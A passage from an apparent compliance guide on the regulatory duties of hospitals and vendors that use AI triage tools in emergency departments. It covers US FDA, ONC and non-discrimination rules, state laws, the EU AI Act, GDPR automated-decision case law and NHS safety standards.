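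Software has to meet all four criteria, so a time-critical triage product fails whether time pressure falls under criterion 3 or criterion 4. The lack of a definition of "time-critical" is a bigger problem than the disagreement over which criterion applies, because it leaves each vendor to decide whether its own product is time-critical.

### What to ask the vendor

A vendor does not need FDA's permission to market a product as non-device CDS. The vendor assesses for itself whether the product qualifies, and FDA may disagree later. The compliance officer should therefore get the vendor's position in writing and ask for the accompanying documents.

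If the vendor has FDA clearance, the officer should read the cleared intended use. Clearance to detect sepsis, for example, does not cover recommending an acuity level for every arriving patient. If the vendor claims non-device status, it should supply an analysis of all four criteria that reflects the January 29 guidance and explains why triage is not time-critical. If it relies on FDA's allowance for single recommendations, it should identify the example that its product resembles. The statement that "the nurse always makes the final decision" does not establish non-device status, because the same is true of the stroke and sepsis tools that FDA regards as devices.

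The classification also affects the hospital's duties. Under FDA's reporting rules (21 CFR part 803), a hospital that learns that a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death must report the death to FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. It must report serious injuries to the manufacturer within the same period. A hospital that has accepted a vendor's claim that its product is not a device, without checking it, may not realise that these deadlines apply.

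### What the record software must show and capture

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies electronic health record software. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) describes the certification programme as voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. More than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The certification requirements apply to software developers, and hospitals benefit from them only indirectly.

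The certification rule's section on decision support, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), distinguishes two kinds of tool. A predictive tool, such as TriageGO, derives relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation. An evidence-based tool is any other tool that actively presents advice to clinicians as they work, such as a program that prompts the nurse to reconsider the triage level whenever an adult's heart rate is above 100.

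Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises them:

- the tool's developer and funder
- what the tool is for, and for which patients
- risks and limitations that the developer knows about
- the training data
- the validation method and the measured performance
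- plans for maintenance and monitoring

Evidence-based tools have a shorter list. Developers of certified software have also had to analyse and reduce the risks of the predictive tools they supply.

These duties have never covered every triage tool. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that they apply when the developer supplies the predictive tool as part of its certified product, whether or not it built the tool. If a hospital buys a triage tool separately and connects it to its record system, the record system's developer does not have to produce the attributes for it.

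The rule also requires certified software to let users give electronic feedback on a recommendation and to let selected staff export the feedback data. The exported data must include at least the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date, the location and any comment the user made. This is the closest thing in federal law to a decision record, meaning the stored account of one recommendation, who saw it, what was decided and why.

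The duty to capture user feedback applies only to evidence-based tools. Certified software must be able to record how a nurse responded to a simple heart rate prompt, but this requirement doesn't cover her response to a triage level recommended by a machine-learning model. The software only has to provide the function, and federal rules don't require hospitals or nurses to use it.

### What changes on December 28

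ONC finalised a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, in October. According to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the congressional watchdog GAO, the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for a few provisions that start on January 1. The existing certification requirements remain in place until then.

Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule removes the source attributes, the risk management requirement and the developer's duty to keep both up to date. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, as Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* describes, but it removed 14. It kept the decision support criterion but removed the disclosure requirements inside it, as proposed.

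Nonalgorithmic does not list feedback data among what HTI-5 removes. A hospital that wants to use the feedback function for a rule-based tool should confirm with its software developer that the function will still be available in January, and check the amended text of 170.315(b)(11). Removing it would make no difference for machine-learning tools, because the duty never applied to them.

ONC gave three reasons for ending the disclosures: clinicians rarely opened them during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. The first reason is probably correct, since a busy triage nurse is not going to read 31 fields about a model's training data. But a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and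 monitor software, for whom the disclosures were useful even if nurses never read them.

FDA does not review non-device clinical decision support (CDS). If a vendor classifies its triage tool as non-device CDS, neither FDA nor the certification programme will require anyone to check how the tool was validated. The only remaining rule is the non-discrimination rule, which does not cover accuracy in general.

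A hospital can fill much of this gap through its contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring the 31 attributes in the purchase agreement and with every model update. A vendor that claims its software is not a device will find this hard to refuse, because FDA's guidance on criterion 4 already recommends describing the intended users and patients, the inputs, the development data and the validation results. If the vendor has no such description, the hospital should doubt the vendor's claim to be outside FDA's authority.

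### The federal non-discrimination rule

The main federal duty on the hospital itself comes from 45 CFR 92.210, a regulation under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It applies to health programmes that receive federal financial assistance, which includes nearly every hospital with an emergency department. The regulation has three parts:

- The hospital must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of patient care decision support tools. This has applied since July 2024.
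- It must make reasonable efforts, on a continuing basis, to identify tools with inputs that measure any of those characteristics. This has applied since May 2025.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. This has also applied since May 2025.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the wider section 1557 rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The duties on decision support tools remained in force, and ONC relied on them a year later to justify HTI-5.

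The definition of a tool includes anything, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, so it covers a paper triage scale as well as an AI model. It applies whether or not FDA considers the software a device.

The duty to identify and reduce risk covers a tool like TriageGO because age and sex are among its inputs. It almost certainly also covers a language model that reads triage notes, since notes usually begin with both. The hospital does not have to remove these inputs. Age is medically relevant to chest pain, and a tool that ignored it could easily be less safe for older patients. But the hospital does have to show that it considered how the tool uses them and acted on any problem it found.

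Removing an input would not guarantee fairness. A search for inputs that measure race could miss a tool like the cost-based algorithm described earlier, which underestimated Black patients' needs. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to the use of such a tool. The hospital should therefore check the tool's results for each patient group, even when the vendor's list of inputs looks harmless.

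The regulation does not define "reasonable efforts" or prescribe a form for hospitals to complete. When issuing the regulation, the Department of Health and Human Services listed considerations such as the hospital's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating its tools. A large hospital that adjusted a vendor's thresholds and never checked the results would struggle to show that its efforts were reasonable.

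The silent test is good evidence here, provided the hospital keeps the results for each group and a note of what it decided. The hospital should compare the tool with its own nurses as well as with an ideal of equal treatment. Sax and colleagues found racial differences in undertriage when nurses assigned the triage levels, so continuing without software isn't necessarily fairer.

### State laws on review and disclosure

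States impose duties that federal law does not, and these duties vary considerably from state to state. In Texas, for example, two recent laws deal with AI in patient care.

Texas Senate Bill 1188 took effect on September 1, 2025. It allows a health care practitioner to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on a diagnosis or course of treatment based on the patient's medical record. The practitioner must be acting within the scope of their licence, must tell patients about the use of AI, and must review all records created with AI, in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. Civil penalties are up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and much higher for a deliberate one.

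It is unclear whether recommending an acuity level is a "diagnostic purpose". A level determines how soon someone receives care without naming an illness, and a tool that works only from what the nurse has just typed may make little use of the existing medical record. But a tool that draws on past diagnoses to predict emergency surgery looks very much like a diagnostic aid. A hospital would be prudent to assume that the law applies, since to comply, the nurse only has to review anything the software writes into the chart and the hospital only has to tell patients that it uses AI.

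The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (House Bill 149) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires a provider that uses an AI system in relation to a health care service or treatment to disclose this to the patient or the patient's representative no later than the day the service begins. In an emergency, the provider can wait until disclosure is reasonably possible, so a nurse can attend to a patient who is losing consciousness before explaining the software.

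The scope of this duty is also debatable. It refers back to a disclosure that government agencies must make when consumers interact with an AI system, and a patient does not interact with a score that only the nurse can see. A single notice, included in the registration papers and posted in the waiting room, could satisfy both Texas laws, as long as staff can inform patients who arrive too ill to read it.

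California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a health facility uses generative AI to produce messages to patients about their clinical information. Each message must carry a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it first. The law covers a chatbot that messages patients about how urgently they need care, but not a score on a nurse's screen.

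These laws may change. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so hospitals still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes. The Texas Legislature could amend both laws in its next regular session, which begins in January 2027. The compliance officer should check the current text before launch and at least once a year afterwards.

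### What the Joint Commission expects

The Joint Commission accredits most American hospitals, so its advice is influential even when it is optional. In September 2025, the Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training.

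The two organisations issued this as voluntary guidance, separate from the accreditation standards, so a hospital did not risk its accreditation simply by not following it. They also announced plans for more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. A hospital due for a survey should check whether any of this has since been added to the standards.

For triage, the most useful parts of the guidance are those on monitoring and event reporting. HTI-5 ends the developer's certification duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, so it is more important for the hospital to name someone to watch for declining performance. The guidance also encourages hospitals to share reports of AI-related safety events confidentially with outside bodies such as patient safety organisations. Several hospitals with the same product could then recognise a pattern in failures that each may see only once.

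### No federal rule requires a record of how the recommendation was used

No federal rule requires a nurse or doctor to record whether they saw an AI triage recommendation, whether they followed it, or why they departed from it. FDA's guidance covers what software shows the clinician, while the certification rule covers what software can store, and its feedback requirement excludes predictive tools. The non-discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to prevent discrimination, but it doesn't require an entry for each patient.

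More general rules do not fill the gap. Medicare's conditions of participation (42 CFR 482.24) require a medical record that supports the diagnosis and describes the patient's progress, but they do not mention software recommendations. The federal security rule for health information (45 CFR 164.312) requires systems to record activity, which produces an automatic, time-stamped audit log. The log may show that a nurse opened a chart at 14:02 and entered level 3 at 14:04, but not necessarily that the software had recommended level 2.

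The Texas requirement to review AI-created records does not include a duty to explain each override, meaning a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. A hospital that wants these explanations must require them in its own policy. One reason to do so is that missing records can become a problem in a malpractice case.

In Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation, software helps decide whether Medicare will cover a treatment. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Insurance decisions are very different from triage, but the public learned how often reviewers disagreed with the software only because someone had kept both the AI's answer and the final decision.

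The table lists each duty with the evidence a hospital should hold. Where a rule does not specify evidence, the last column lists the evidence that would best support the hospital if a regulator asked.

| Duty | Who bears it | Evidence to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with device law, or meet all four criteria for non-device CDS | Vendor | FDA clearance that covers acuity levels, or a written analysis of each criterion |
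| Report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device | Hospital, if the tool is a device | Written procedure and copies of reports |
| Disclose source attributes and manage risks, until December 28, 2026 | Developer of certified record software, for predictive tools it supplies | Attributes for the installed version, then the same information under contract |
| Provide exportable feedback data | Developer of certified record software, for evidence-based tools only | A test export, and confirmation that the function continues after HTI-5 |
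| Avoid discrimination, and identify and reduce its risk | Hospital | List of tools and their inputs, test results by patient group, decisions taken |
| Review AI-created records and tell patients about AI (Texas Senate Bill 1188) | Practitioner | Sign-off in the chart and a copy of the patient notice |
| Disclose AI used in a service or treatment (Texas House Bill 149) | Provider of the service | Dated notice, and a procedure for emergencies |
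| Label AI-generated clinical messages (California Assembly Bill 3030) | Health facility | Sample messages with the notice, or proof of review by a licensed provider |
| Follow the Joint Commission's AI guidance (issued as voluntary) | Hospital | AI policy, named owner, monitoring results, training records |
| Record how a clinician used each recommendation | Nobody, under federal rules | The hospital's own policy and the records it produces |

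## Establishing what European and British rules require

European law comes closer than American law to requiring a record of how staff use a triage recommendation, but most of the relevant duties do not apply yet. They are in the EU AI Act, which has been taking effect in stages since 2024. The Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems and divides those duties between the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. When a hospital buys a triage tool, the vendor is normally the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

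A hospital can become a provider without meaning to. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) that an organisation that changes a tool's purpose may take on the developer's duties. A department that instructs a general-purpose chatbot to assign acuity levels has probably changed its purpose. The department would then need technical documentation, a risk management system and a conformity assessment (a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements). Few emergency departments could produce these.

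### Why emergency triage counts as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate emergency calls or set priorities for sending out emergency services, and it ends with "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The grammar is muddled because, read literally, the last part is about dispatching triage systems, which makes no sense.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify as high-risk an AI system that prioritises patients in an emergency department without performing clinical assessment or diagnosis. They also classify as high-risk software that listens to an emergency call and warns the call-taker of a life-threatening condition, but not software that only transcribes the call.

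The Commission issued these guidelines for consultation, with comments due by July 23, 2026. Even the final version will not be binding. A hospital should check the Commission's AI Act Service Desk for an adopted version before relying on the wording of any example.

A vendor cannot avoid the classification by pointing out that a nurse makes the final decision. According to the Commission's draft, human involvement does not change whether a use falls within Annex III. It can only help show that the system does something minor, such as a preparatory task or improving work a person has already finished. For example, a display that shows first responders where casualties are and their body temperature, without ranking them, is exempt.

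A vendor probably could not use this exemption for a second check, even though the nurse has already entered a level when the software runs, because the exemption does not cover systems that profile people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines profiling to include using personal data to predict someone's health, which includes estimating a patient's risk of needing intensive care.

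### When the tool is also a medical device

The EU Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, covers software that its manufacturer intends for medical purposes such as diagnosis, prediction or prognosis. A tool such as TriageGO, which predicts whether a patient will need critical care or emergency surgery, easily fits this definition. Unlike FDA's approach, the definition does not depend on whether the nurse has time to review the reasons for a recommendation.

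The device's class depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Under rule 11 of the regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. For class IIa and above, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products, before the device goes on sale.

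A triage vendor that claims class I therefore needs to justify that classification. It may be relying on a declaration under the older device directive, which transitional rules allow until the end of 2028 under certain conditions. The hospital should ask for the declaration of conformity and any notified body certificate, and check that the stated purpose includes recommending acuity levels.

A device that a notified body must assess is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, which covers regulated products. It is less clear whether such a device is also high-risk under Annex III. Osborne Clarke reads the draft guidelines as applying both classifications. But one paragraph of the draft assigns triage systems to Annex III if they "do not constitute medical devices", which suggests that a tool falls under one classification or the other. The draft's emergency department example also excludes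 clinical assessment, so it may not describe the tools that hospitals buy.

Osborne Clarke is probably right that a system can be both a regulated product and an Annex III system. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, sets out which conformity assessment a provider must follow when a system is both, and that provision would be pointless if no system could be. The question affects patients directly, because the duty to tell them about the system, the fundamental rights impact assessment and the right to an explanation all depend on Annex III.

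### What applies now and what applies later

The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026. The July regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table shows how the postponement affects a triage tool.

| Rule | Applies from | Effect on a triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | May 2018 | Impact assessment for data protection, and limits on automated decisions |
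| Medical Device Regulation | May 2021 | A tool that is a device needs the right class and a CE mark |
| AI Act, Article 4 | February 2025, reworded July 2026 | The hospital must support staff in learning about AI |
| AI Act, Article 50 | August 2, 2026 | A chatbot must make clear to patients that they are dealing with AI |
| AI Act, high-risk rules for Annex III systems | December 2, 2027 | Logging, oversight, monitoring and the hospital's impact assessment |
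| AI Act, high-risk rules for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | Logging, oversight and monitoring |

The regulation does not state which date applies to a tool that falls under both classifications. A hospital should plan for December 2027, because preparing eight months early is a much smaller problem than missing the deadline.

Article 4 is already in force but fairly undemanding. The hospital must take measures that suit its staff's experience and the patients concerned, but it need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of knowledge. A dated training programme covering the tool's known weaknesses, with attendance records, should be enough. Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out. It matters more for a chatbot that questions patients than for a score on a nurse's screen.

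The July regulation also adds Article 4a, which lets deployers, including hospitals, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to check a tool for bias, but does not require these checks. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could affect people's health or lead to discrimination. The hospital must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards.

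Some tools may be exempt from the high-risk rules for years. If a vendor lawfully placed a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that selling a single unit before the date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A hospital could therefore buy a tool in 2029 that has never had to meet the logging or oversight requirements.

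For systems intended for use by public authorities, this protection ends on August 2, 2030. The Act does not define "public authority", so it is unclear whether a publicly owned hospital counts as one. It is also unclear when refitting a model to local patients becomes a significant design change. The simplest solution is a contract that requires the vendor to meet the high-risk rules from December 2027, regardless of when it first sold the product.

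### Logging, information and oversight (Articles 12 to 14)

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. The Article sets minimum log contents, including who verified each result, for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, but not for triage systems.

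A log that stores each recommendation and its time, but not which nurse saw it or what triage level she chose, could therefore comply with Article 12. Before buying, the hospital should obtain a sample log from the vendor and check that staff can match each entry to a patient's chart. It should keep the sample and a description of every event the system records.

Article 13 requires the vendor to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", in the wording reproduced by activeMind.legal's *Article 13*. These must cover the tool's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks, required inputs and oversight measures, and where appropriate its performance for particular groups of patients. This is much of the information that HTI-5 will stop requiring from American developers of record software.

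The hospital needs the instructions for the version it has installed, and evidence that it turned them into local rules. For example, if the vendor tested the tool only on adults, the hospital's policy should state that nurses must not use it for children, and preferably the hospital should also switch the software off for those patients.

Article 14 deals with human oversight. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

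- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output, in any particular case
- stop it safely

The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but it only requires the provider to enable people to "remain aware" of it. A warning on the login screen might satisfy this duty even if every nurse went on accepting wrong recommendations. The Act sets no maximum rate of commission errors and does not require anyone to measure them.

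Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A triage nurse can override a recommendation for the patient in front of her, but she is unlikely to notice that the tool has been undertriaging older patients for a month. The hospital therefore needs to give each nurse the authority to override and name someone to review results across patients.

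*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer and show what that person can decide, what triggers an intervention, how staff escalate a problem and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. For triage, this could be a two-page procedure and a record of each time someone used it.

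For medical devices, the July regulation allows the Commission to limit the duties in Articles 12 to 14, along with several other provider duties, where device law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify the details. It cannot use this power to limit the hospital's own duties in Articles 26 and 27.

### Keeping the logs and running the system (Articles 19 and 26)

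Both the vendor and the hospital must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the vendor's duty, and Article 26 contains the hospital's.

Six months is too short a time to keep triage logs. A family may not complain until months after a death, and a legal claim can take years. German law, for instance, requires doctors to keep treatment records for 10 years after treatment ends. A hospital that deleted its triage logs after six months would still have the acuity level but might have lost the only evidence of what the software recommended. A hospital can reasonably keep the log entry for each recommendation for as long as it keeps the chart, if it can justify the period under data protection law.

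A vendor that runs the software on its own servers may hold the only copy of the records, so the contract should give the hospital regular exports and a full copy when it ends. The hospital should keep a retention schedule that names the triage tool, along with proof that someone has retrieved an old entry. IAPP notes that organisations usually have a retention policy but often cannot show that it covers a specific AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the data.

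Article 26 also contains most of the hospital's day-to-day duties:

| Duty | What the hospital should hold |
|---|---|
| Use the system according to its instructions | Local policy, and a list of permitted patients and settings |
| Make sure that input data under its control is relevant and representative | Checks for missing or delayed vital signs |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the provider and the authority if it may present a risk | Monitoring reports and a tested procedure for triage without the tool |
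| Report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider | Contact list and copies of reports |
| Inform affected staff and their representatives before use | Dated notice and minutes of any meeting |
| Check registration in the EU database, if the hospital is a public authority | Copy of the database entry |
| Tell patients that the hospital uses the system, if it falls under Annex III | Patient notice, and a procedure for people too ill to read it |

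Staff representatives are likely to ask who can see the logs, because they show how often each nurse disagreed with the tool as well as whether the tool is faulty. A hospital that intends to use the logs for learning should say so in writing before launch, or nurses may accept recommendations to protect themselves.

A hospital that breaches Article 26 could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies.

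### The fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27)

Before first using an Annex III system, a public hospital, or a private one that provides public services, must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Article 27 requires the assessment to describe:

- where the system fits into the hospital's work
- how long and how often the hospital will use it
- which groups of people it could affect
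- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how human oversight will work
- what the hospital will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

For a triage tool, this should be specific, not just a general statement about fairness. The section on risks might report that, in silent testing, the tool assigned level 3 more often than nurses did to critically ill patients who needed an interpreter. The section on oversight could then require a nurse to reassess those patients with an interpreter, whatever level the tool recommends.

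The hospital must send the results to the national market surveillance authority and update the assessment when something changes. The GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment for large-scale processing of health data, and under the July amendment the hospital may cross-refer to that document or copy in the relevant parts. The EU's AI Office must provide a questionnaire template.

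*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal article, argues that Article 27 sets a minimum and lets member states scrutinise public bodies more strictly. Hospitals should therefore check national rules as well as the template.

### The right to an explanation (Article 86)

Article 86 gives people affected by a deployer's decision a right to an explanation if the decision was based on an Annex III system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

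Suppose the woman with abdominal pain waits three hours at level 3 and then collapses from internal bleeding. If she asks what role the software played, the hospital cannot answer her from the acuity level in her chart alone. Article 86 does not explicitly require a decision record, but a hospital without one would find it very hard to comply.

It is uncertain whether patients can already use this right. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, so on its face it has applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027. A patient could argue that the right applies anyway because Annex III already lists emergency triage. The hospital has a better argument if the tool is on the market before the rules begin, because the Act then applies only after a significant design change. Since a patient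 may have a similar right under the GDPR, a hospital should already be prepared to explain its decisions.

The AI Act does not define a "clear and meaningful" explanation. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the interpretation of the GDPR carries over to the Act. This is plausible because the two laws use similar language. If so, the Court of Justice's rulings on credit scoring would be relevant to hospitals.

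### When a confirmed recommendation becomes an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An acuity level can have such effects when it determines whether a seriously ill person waits ten minutes or three hours. It is harder to say whether the decision is still "solely" automated when a nurse has to click "accept".

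The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case.

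The Court reasoned partly that the applicant would otherwise have no effective way to get an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it. A hospital could argue that triage has no such gap because the hospital is responsible for both the tool and the decision. That argument is weaker if the vendor keeps the tool's thresholds secret, because the hospital then knows little more than the bank did.

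Suppose a triage nurse receives 500 recommendations in a month and overrides five. Her 99% agreement rate alone cannot show whether she relied on the software, though it looks much like the bank's reliance on SCHUFA's scores.

A clinician might accept the software's triage level for 495 of 500 patients and override it for five. If she recorded her own judgement before seeing the software's, the hospital might find that she had already chosen the same level for 480 patients and changed her mind for 15. The software then altered at most 15 decisions, and she may have had good reasons for changing her mind. If she never formed a view of her own, the software in effect set the level for 495 patients. A court could reasonably treat those as automated decisions, even though she clicked to accept each one.

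Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions only where a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When a decision uses health data, the hospital also needs either explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest. Someone arriving with chest pain is poorly placed to give free and informed consent to automated triage, so in practice the hospital has to make sure that nurses really do make the triage decisions.

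In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a separate package of digital reforms, so a hospital should check the current text before writing its policy.

### What the explanation has to contain

In February 2025, the Court ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria on what people can learn about an automated decision. An automated credit check had rated a customer a poor risk, so a mobile phone company refused her a contract that cost about €10 a month. She asked how the check had worked.

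The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

If the nurse in the example simply accepted level 3 for the woman with abdominal pain, an adequate explanation might be:

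"The program used your age, sex, heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and main complaint. It recommended level 3, and the nurse accepted that. It would have recommended level 2 if your blood pressure had been slightly lower."

The last sentence is the difficult one to produce, because someone has to rerun the same version of the model with a different blood pressure. That is possible only if the hospital or the vendor has kept that version and the original inputs. A general leaflet about how the software works would not meet the Court's standard, because it would not explain this patient's result.

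A vendor may object that the explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, the company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the vendor's interests against the patient's. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. A hospital should therefore have a contractual right to the information, because the hospital will have to respond to the patient.

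If the nurse genuinely makes the decision herself, it may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, leaving the patient with no right to this explanation under that regulation. Article 86 of the AI Act is broader. It covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, even if they are not solely automated, so it still applies when the nurse uses that output and exercises careful judgement.

### Clinical safety standards in the NHS

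England has its own safety standards for health software, and the EU AI Act does not govern a hospital's use of a triage tool there. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the software. Both are information standards under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. They cover health IT in general, so they can apply to a tool that does not use AI.

Both standards require a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training in managing risk. Under DCB0160, the hospital has to produce three main documents:

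- a clinical risk management plan, which sets out who does what and how much risk is acceptable
- a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how it could harm patients and what reduces the risk
- a clinical safety case report, which argues from this evidence that the software is safe enough to use

One hazard is that a triage tool shows level 3 for a patient with sepsis because the blood pressure reading did not arrive. The hazard log should give the likely cause, the possible harm, and how serious and likely that harm is. It should also list the controls, such as hiding the recommendation when a vital sign is missing, and record how much risk remains. Automation bias should have its own entry, since a nurse may accept a wrong level even when the software is working as designed.

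The hospital cannot simply adopt the manufacturer's safety case, because the manufacturer does not know that one department has a single triage nurse at night, or that its record system takes several minutes to transfer vital signs. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so the safety officer should check which versions are in force before starting work and again before any major update.

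### The medicines regulator and NHS England

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and software with a medical purpose can be a device. These regulations are older than the EU's and can place software in a lower class, sometimes class I, for which manufacturers can declare conformity themselves. The MHRA has been planning to tighten the classification of software. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

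*AI-Triage Devices*, a buyer's guide by the regulatory consultancy Hardian Health and the vendor Visiba Group, warns that marketing an AI triage device without the right approval is illegal and that buyers are responsible for checking. The advice is sound, although both companies benefit commercially from it. A hospital should ask for the device's class, its UKCA or CE certificate and its MHRA registration, and compare the device's intended purpose with how staff will use it.

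Stricter rules for monitoring the safety of medical devices after sale took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. Manufacturers must collect safety information more systematically and report serious incidents. Hospital staff can report a suspected fault to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, and should include the software version.

NHS England interprets medical purpose broadly. In its April 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the notes, it advises that software using generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device. Software that recommends how urgently to treat someone is arguably at least as close to medical care. NHS buyers also use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a questionnaire covering clinical safety, data protection, security, compatibility with other systems and ease of use.

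### Britain's new law on automated decisions

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. They define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

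The change lets organisations make more automated decisions using ordinary personal data, as long as they provide safeguards. It has much less effect on triage, because the law still restricts full automation of significant decisions that use health data, even in part. Full automation of these decisions is broadly limited to cases of explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

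The nurse with the 99% agreement rate would therefore face much the same test in London as in Berlin. British courts may take the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings into account but need not follow them, because both came after the UK left the EU's legal system. Even so, the word "meaningful" supports a similar test. The nurse was meaningfully involved if she examined the patient, considered the recommendation and could easily change it. The department would struggle to show this if it expected her to click "accept" within seconds.

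If the decision counts as solely automated, the hospital must tell the patient about it and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards suit a refused loan better than emergency triage, where a successful challenge the next day may come too late. A hospital would do better to let patients and relatives ask a nurse for a reassessment while the patient is still waiting.

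## How clinicians come to over-rely on recommendations

European and British rules depend on clinicians noticing when the software is wrong and overriding it. Automation bias makes them less likely to do so. In experiments, doctors and nurses did much worse when they were given wrong advice, and neither long experience nor training fully protected them. Clinicians also ignore correct advice, sometimes for understandable reasons. Hospitals want appropriate reliance, which means that clinicians follow correct recommendations and override wrong ones.

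### Why careful people accept wrong answers

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines and each other, trace over-reliance to limited attention, trust built by a run of correct outputs, the time and effort needed to check recommendations, and responsibility spread over several people. Triage probably makes all four problems worse, especially the difficulty of checking.

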